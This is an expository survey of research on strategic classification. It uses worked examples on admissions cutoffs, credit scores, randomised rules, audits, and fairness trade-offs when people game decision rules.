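Finding the best partial announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, even with a single score. A fast method exists if people consider all the possible marks equally likely. Evaluators may also withhold a rule for reasons unrelated to gaming. Cohen and colleagues mention trade secrets, as with the FICO score, and privacy law, such as the European Union's GDPR.

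### Guessing from past rules

If an evaluator changes its rule often, people may know only the earlier versions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule gets γ times the weight of the next one, so applicants have a long memory when γ is close to 1.

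Suppose qualified applicants can present either of two certificates, while unqualified ones can present only the first. A college that has long accepted only the first certificate learns this and switches to the second. If it announces the change, it makes no more mistakes. If it doesn't, qualified applicants keep presenting the first certificate until the new rule outweighs the old one in their average. This takes seven rounds with γ = 0.9 and 69 with γ = 0.99. If a qualified person applies in each of those rounds, the college wrongly rejects them all.

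Secrecy also makes it harder for the evaluator to learn. Many algorithms for repeated games treat a rejected person's features as genuine, but someone who guesses the rule wrong may change their features and still be rejected. If k different profiles can turn into the one the evaluator sees, the evaluator can't tell which one the person started with.

Shao and colleagues proved that the two problems together multiply the number of mistakes by at most about k/(1 − γ), ignoring a logarithmic factor. They also constructed cases in which an evaluator that doesn't randomise can't avoid the factor k, and others in which it can't avoid 1/(1 − γ). These results describe the worst case and assume that some rule would have made no mistakes if the evaluator had used it throughout. If the list of candidate rules is short, the evaluator can limit its mistakes by accepting any profile that at least one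 remaining rule accepts. The number of mistakes is then at most proportional to the length of the list, however long people's memories are.

### Rules that leave something to chance

An evaluator can publish its whole rule and still leave people uncertain about the outcome if part of the rule is a random draw. Random draws can reduce wasteful competition for a fixed number of places, and they can also improve accuracy when places are unlimited. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with two profiles. Half the population has profile 1 and is unqualified, and the other half has profile 2 and is qualified. A person gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by changing from profile 1 to profile 2.

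If the evaluator accepts only profile 2, everyone at profile 1 moves there and half of the decisions are wrong. No other fixed rule does better. If it instead always accepts profile 2 and accepts profile 1 half the time, moving raises a person's chance of acceptance by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so nobody moves. The evaluator is then right about everyone at profile 2 and half of those at profile 1, so its accuracy is 75%.

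The example works only if there is no profile beyond 2. The college with a hundred applicants already makes no errors with a cutoff of 60, so a random rule can't improve its accuracy, but it can save qualified applicants their 55 points of coaching. Suppose the chance of admission rises by about 9.5 percentage points with each point scored, from 5% at 45 to 100% at 55. Admission is worth 10.5 points of effort, so the added chance from scoring one more point is worth no more than the one point of effort it takes, and nobody takes coaching. The college then makes about 2.6 errors on average, while qualified applicants save effort equal to the value of 5.2 admissions.

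Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the costs that qualified people bear. They prove that, for a single score and under mild assumptions about costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change their features.

A random rule is hard to keep to. Once nobody has taken coaching, the college sees everyone's true score and could avoid all errors by quietly applying a mark of 50. Braverman and Garg proved that whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one, the evaluator can gain by breaking its promise. If applicants expect this, they go back to coaching. With several colleges, an applicant gets several chances at a lucky draw, so the colleges would have to coordinate their odds. The law may also require that applicants with identical features get identical outcomes.

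A less precise measurement can have the same effect without a lottery. In the example with two profiles, suppose that people at 1 look like people at 2 half the time, for instance because a test is short. A fixed rule that accepts anyone who looks like 2 then has an accuracy of 75%, because moving again brings no net gain. An evaluator can commit to this more easily than to a lottery, since it can't act on information it never collected. Without gaming, the less precise test would only add errors.

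### Drawing one of two rules

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to rules with many features. Their evaluator publishes two rules and, after each person has responded, picks one at random to apply to that person. The mix can discourage gaming in three ways. Someone who could satisfy either rule but not both has to choose one, and is accepted only half the time. Someone else may decide that a 50% chance of acceptance isn't worth the effort. And someone who already satisfies one rule may keep that 50% chance rather than change to satisfy the other rule too.

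All three effects can also apply to qualified people. When the two rules are equally good on their own, mixing them helps if the effects fall more on unqualified people than on qualified ones. The best pairs are therefore accurate on honest data but hard to satisfy at the same time, for example because they use different features.

Geary and Gouk tested pairs of decision trees on three public datasets, with simulated responses. The best pair they found was more accurate than the best single tree by up to 13 percentage points on card fraud data, 8 on consumer credit data and 15 on housing data. These are the gains at the level of gaming difficulty where the pair helped most on each dataset. When gaming was very difficult or almost effortless, mixing trees had no advantage. Using more than two trees made little further difference.

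They also compared the mix with a single tree that the evaluator keeps secret. At first the hidden tree was at least as accurate as the mix, and much more accurate on the credit and housing data. Then the simulated applicants began to share their results, with 5% of the reports wrong. On the card fraud data, the hidden tree's accuracy fell within 100 reports to what it would have been if the tree had been public, which was below the mix's accuracy. The mix kept its advantage because applicants can't use past draws to predict the next one.

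Unlike a hidden rule, a published mix can satisfy a legal demand for transparency. But two people with the same features may still get different decisions, and Geary and Gouk acknowledge that this raises valid questions about fairness. Applicants also have to trust that the evaluator draws at random, which may require an outside audit of the draws.

### Checking what people claim

The methods above treat an easily faked feature as something the evaluator has to live with. In practice, lenders verify income and tax authorities audit returns. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the evaluator choose a decision rule together with a policy for checking each feature. The evaluator publishes both. Faking a feature then costs

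cost of the fake + p·Δ

where p is the probability that a check catches it and Δ is the difference in value between being accepted and being caught.

In their example, a loan applicant is one point short of acceptance. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so Δ = 2. The applicant can inflate their income, misreport their assets, or earn a credential that nobody can fake.

| Chance of catching a fake | Inflate income | Misreport assets | Earn the credential |
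|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The applicant misreports their assets when the chance of a check is 5%, but earns the credential when it is 40%. In general, checks deter a fake if p·Δ is at least as large as what the person would save by faking. Misreporting assets saves 0.4 here, so a 20% chance is just enough. If the credential cost more than acceptance is worth, the lender would need a 40% chance to deter the fake, and the applicant would then give up instead of improving.

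The decision rule affects how much checking the lender needs. Suppose the rule doubles the weight on assets and the applicant is still one point short. A fake half as large is now enough and costs 0.1, so the lender needs a 25% chance of catching it. A lender that doesn't check is usually advised to reduce the weight on such a feature, as the robust rule in Kenya did, but one that does check can keep using a feature that is informative about honest applicants.

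If checks are expensive, the lender may do best to deter only people with more to lose and tolerate cheating by the rest. Someone who loses only the loan when caught has a Δ of 1, and deterring them from misreporting their assets takes a 40% chance instead of 20%. Checks also sometimes flag honest people, so once they are frequent enough to deter cheating, more checks would only add false accusations. Welfare is therefore highest at the point where cheating just stops.

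A 40% chance with a Δ of 1 deters the same people as a 10% chance with a Δ of 4. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and mild penalties. The law may therefore need to cap penalties. If people can fake several features and the evaluator has a fixed budget for checks, finding the allocation of checks that deters the most cheating is NP-hard. There is a fast method if the evaluator can pay for as many checks as it wants.

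The model behind these results assumes that the cost of a change is proportional to its size, and that the chance of being caught depends on which feature someone fakes, not on how much they fake it. It also assumes that the evaluator controls the checks, but in Colombia officials changed the answers in the same municipalities that processed the interviews. Camacho and Conover found a larger jump at 47 where mayoral elections were closer. The jump was slightly smaller where there were more community organisations or newspaper readers to notice cheating. One standard deviation more of either was associated with a jump 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller.

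## Credit applicants with unequal means: who bears the cost

Some Americans who would repay a loan anyway open extra credit lines just to raise their credit scores. If a lender raises its cutoff to guard against gaming, more of them have to. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this side effect with the social burden, the average of the least that each qualified person would have to spend to be accepted:

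social burden of f = average, over people with y = 1, of the lowest c(x, x') such that f accepts x'

The average includes qualified people who find it too burdensome to get approved and give up, so it doesn't depend on everyone responding as the model predicts. It leaves out unqualified people, partly because a loan they can't repay may harm them.

### Why accuracy raises the burden

When the college with a hundred applicants raises its pass mark from 50 to 60 to avoid all errors, the social burden rises from zero to 1.1 per qualified applicant. Milli and colleagues proved that an evaluator faces this trade-off between accuracy and social burden whenever moving to features that suggest a higher chance of being qualified costs something, the cost grows the further a person moves, and moving to features that suggest a lower chance is free.

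Under such costs, as under separable ones, every rule works like a cutoff, here on an applicant's chance of being qualified. If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate cutoff would be 50%. When people do respond, a lower cutoff can't be more accurate, because it only lets in more people who are probably unqualified. So any rule more accurate than the 50% cutoff must use a higher one, which costs more to reach for every qualified person below it.

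The proof covers only fixed rules. A random rule like Braverman and Garg's can reduce errors without leading anyone to take coaching.

Milli and colleagues think evaluators should often choose a cutoff between the two extremes, which are 50 and 60 here. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may find it very hard to change anything in their applications, but an aid organisation with limited supplies can't ignore gaming either. Retraining can also lead to a compromise. In the college example, every cutoff from 55 to 60 was stable. Milli and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the stable cutoffs always form a range whose top end is the most accurate and most burdensome cutoff.

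### Credit scores of black and white borrowers

The burden may also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically required a 58 for their best rates. Borrowers counted as qualified if they did not fall 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. Among qualified borrowers, black people tended to have lower scores than white people.

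The researchers then assumed that each extra point costs everyone the same amount. Raising the cutoff by a point adds that amount to the burden of every reliable borrower below it, so the average burden rises faster in the group with a larger share of its reliable borrowers below the cutoff. Suppose a point costs 1, and 30% of reliable borrowers in one group and 60% in another are below the cutoff. Raising the cutoff by a point adds about 0.3 to the first group's average burden and 0.6 to the second's. If a point costs the second group 2 instead of 1, its average burden rises by about 1.2.

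In the simulation, the gap between black and white borrowers widened as the cutoff rose, however hard it was to raise a score. It widened faster when raising a score was harder for black borrowers than for white borrowers. Milli and colleagues consider that difference plausible because paying off debt raises a credit score and is harder on a lower wage. The simulation used real credit scores but assumed how hard they were to raise, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

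A measure that seems innocent can lower the scores of some qualified people. Suppose an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications because careless applicants make more of them. Careful applicants who are not native speakers also make errors, so the employer rates them below equally careful native speakers.

### One mark for two groups

Groups can also start with identical scores and differ only in how much it costs them to raise those scores. Suppose 100 poorer applicants with the same scores apply to the college alongside the original hundred, who are richer. Admission is worth 10.5 to everyone, as before, but each point gained through coaching costs richer applicants 1 and poorer applicants 2, perhaps because the poorer applicants have to give up paid work to attend. Coaching is therefore worthwhile for a gain of up to ten points for richer applicants, but only up to five for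 poorer ones.

| Pass mark | Unqualified richer applicants admitted | Qualified poorer applicants rejected | Social burden, richer | Social burden, poorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 57 | 3 | 2 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 60 | 0 | 5 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

A mark of 60 is right for richer applicants, but with it the college wrongly rejects the poorer ones at 50 to 54. Lowering the mark to 55, which is right for poorer applicants, means the college wrongly admits the richer ones at 45 to 49. Any mark from 55 to 60 results in five errors, and any mark outside that range results in more. The college could avoid all errors by setting a separate mark for each group, but the law often forbids this.

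*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that if one group has higher costs and the evaluator must use one rule for everyone, any sensible rule wrongly accepts only people from the lower-cost group and wrongly rejects only people from the higher-cost group. This holds for a single score with any increasing cost function, and for several features if costs are linear. It also holds if the score understates the higher-cost group's ability, so that its members are qualified at a lower score.

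The evaluator's choice of cutoff depends on how much weight it gives each kind of error. If it weighs them equally, the best cutoff can depend on whether each further point costs more or less than the last. Hu and colleagues show this for two equally large groups with evenly spread scores and proportional costs. The best cutoff is the one that suits the disadvantaged group if each further point costs less than the last, and the one that suits the advantaged group if each costs more. In the table every point costs the same, so the cutoffs tie.

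### A subsidy that hurts its recipients

An obvious remedy is to help poorer applicants pay. Suppose the college uses a mark of 55 and then offers to cover half the cost of their coaching. A point now costs a poorer applicant 1, so everyone can gain ten points and a mark of 60 sorts both groups perfectly. If the college raises the mark to 60, qualified poorer applicants pay the following:

| Starting score | Cost with a mark of 55 and no subsidy | Cost with a mark of 60 and the subsidy |
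|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 52 | 6 | 8 |
| 54 | 2 | 6 |
| 57 | 0 | 3 |

No poorer applicant is better off, and most of those scoring in the fifties are worse off, because the higher mark costs them more than the subsidy saves. Richer applicants lose too, since five unqualified ones no longer get in and the qualified ones scoring below 60 have to buy more coaching without a subsidy. Only the college can gain. It pays 55 in subsidies to avoid five errors, so it gains if each error costs it more than 11.

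Hu and colleagues proved that a subsidy can leave nobody in either group better off, even when the evaluator chooses the subsidy that is best for itself. In their main example, scores run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator covers about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises its cutoff from 0.398 to 0.546. Before the subsidy, the evaluator made no errors on the disadvantaged group. Afterwards, it wrongly rejects members of that group whose initial scores are between 0.3 and 0.348, and nobody in either group benefits.

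The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that subsidies usually do harm. If the college had started with a mark of 60, the same subsidy would have let in the five qualified poorer applicants the college was rejecting and halved the costs of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who wants to help can promise not to change its standard when it introduces the subsidy. If the college kept its mark at 55, poorer applicants would pay half as much as before, but the college would also admit five unqualified ones, for a total of ten errors.

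### When a fair rule becomes less fair

Instead of changing what people pay, an evaluator can require its rule to treat groups more equally, for example by accepting similar shares of each. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, found that such a rule can be less fair than an ordinary one once people respond, even when both groups have the same costs.

Suppose the groups have these shares of people at or above each score:

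| Score | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| 50 | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 40 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 30 | 80% | 75% | 5 |

An evaluator that cares only about accuracy sets the passing score at 50, which leaves a gap of 30 percentage points between the acceptance rates of advantaged and disadvantaged applicants. One that also cares about fairness raises the passing score to 60, which cuts the gap to 10 percentage points, mostly by rejecting advantaged applicants who score in the fifties. If everyone can raise their score by ten points, the results reverse. A passing score of 50 then admits everyone who started at 40 or above, and the gap is 10 percentage points. A passing score of 60 admits everyone who started at 50 or above, and the gap is 30 percentage points, because the applicants the fair rule was meant to exclude can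 now reach 60.

The fair rule now accepts exactly the people the ordinary rule would have accepted if nobody had responded, so its accuracy and gap are the same as the ordinary rule's would have been. Estornell and colleagues show that a stricter fair rule often becomes more accurate than the ordinary rule when people can change their features enough.

The reversal depends on how the evaluator achieved fairness. The evaluator could also have reduced the gap to 10 by lowering the mark to 40 and letting in more disadvantaged people. After everyone responds, that rule accepts people from 30 upwards and the gap falls to 5. Estornell and colleagues proved that, for a single score and under mild conditions on how the groups' scores are distributed, a reversal occurs at some level of gaming if and only if the fair rule is stricter than the ordinary one. The later version of the paper, *Group-Fair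 Classification with Strategic Agents* (2023), reports no reversal when a rule becomes fair by including more people. However, a lower mark also lets in more unqualified people.

In tests on three public datasets, with groups defined by race and responses simulated, fair rules based on a single feature were almost always the stricter ones. With many features, reversals were common in the data on law students and on crime in local communities, but infrequent in the data on reoffending. The law school result is more relevant than the crime result because the crime data cover whole communities, which can hardly game a rule the way an applicant would.

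### Hiding which kind of fairness applies

Lv, Zheng and colleagues, in *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), suggest preventing reversals by telling people less. The evaluator publishes a list of possible fairness criteria, such as equal acceptance rates or equal error rates, without saying which one it uses. They argue that full disclosure makes reversals more likely, while full secrecy leads the evaluator to reject qualified people who don't know what to aim for.

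Applicants in this model apply repeatedly and learn from the results. Suppose they start by giving each of four criteria a 25% chance of being the real one. Someone is then accepted with features that had an 80% chance of success under the first criterion and a 40% chance under each of the other three. By Bayes' rule, the first criterion's chance rises to 40%. The model has a setting that makes applicants learn more slowly than this.

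In simulations on four datasets, partial disclosure led to a smaller gap in acceptance rates than full disclosure and to more qualified people being accepted than secrecy did. Lv and colleagues also prove that applicants eventually work out the real criterion, and then know as much as they would under full disclosure. The fairness advantage may therefore be temporary. In one test with slow learning, the gap rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty, while the measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.545 to 0.573.

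### Treating similar people alike

Even when acceptance rates are equal, two nearly identical people can get very different results. With a cutoff of 60, a richer applicant at 50 spends 10 to reach it and is accepted, while one at 49 spends nothing and is rejected. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, require the difference in treatment between any two people to be at most a fixed multiple of the difference between their features. They prove that a fixed cutoff on a continuous score can't meet this requirement, however large the multiple, because there is always a point below which people stop trying to reach the cutoff, and both their treatment and their spending change abruptly there.

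A random cutoff can meet this requirement. Suppose the college picks a whole-number cutoff from 55 to 64, each equally likely, and announces it before applicants respond. A richer applicant who starts at 49 can reach five of the ten possible cutoffs, and one who starts at 50 can reach six, so a one-point difference in starting score never changes an applicant's chances by more than 10 percentage points. Among the richer applicants, the college makes 2.5 errors on average instead of none. Zuo and Khalili cap the probability of any one cutoff, then use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the most accurate lottery within that cap.

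This reduced accuracy much more in one test than in the other. Accuracy was measured with the F1 score, which takes both kinds of error into account and is 1 for a perfect rule. On simulated borrowers drawn from real credit-score distributions, the largest ratio of difference in treatment to difference in features fell from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On law school records, even the loosest limit lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587.

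Individual fairness did not produce group fairness. In the credit test, the gap between black and white acceptance rates stayed at about 0.355. In the law school test, it rose from 0.443 to 0.476 under the loosest individual fairness limit and fell to 0.350 under the strictest. Zuo and Khalili's method can also limit the group gap, but it then draws cutoffs from a different lottery for each group, which can raise the same legal problem as separate marks.

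### Finding out who games a payment rule

An evaluator that deals with a few large organisations, instead of thousands of applicants, may be able to find out which of them game its rule the most. In the United States, Medicare, the public health programme for older people, pays private insurers more for sicker patients, so an insurer can earn more by recording extra diagnoses. Podimata considers health insurance a promising field for putting research on strategic behaviour into practice, and cites Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), who take a causal approach to detecting gaming in *Who's Gaming the System?*

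Counting diagnoses is not enough, because some insurers really do have sicker patients. Suppose two insurers record a certain illness at these rates:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 75 with the diagnosis | 10% | 15% |
| Patients aged 75 or over with the diagnosis | 30% | 40% |
| Share of patients aged 75 or over | 80% | 20% |
| All patients with the diagnosis | 26% | 20% |

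Insurer A records the illness more often overall, but only because it has older patients. A causal comparison needs the rates at which the two insurers would record the illness if they had the same patients. With equal numbers in the two age groups, A would record it for 20% of patients and B for 27.5%, so an auditor should look at B first.

This comparison ranks the insurers without showing how much either inflates its diagnoses. If only 15% of these patients were really ill, both would be exaggerating. The ranking could also be wrong if B's patients are sicker in ways that age doesn't capture, or if B's doctors find illnesses that A's doctors miss.
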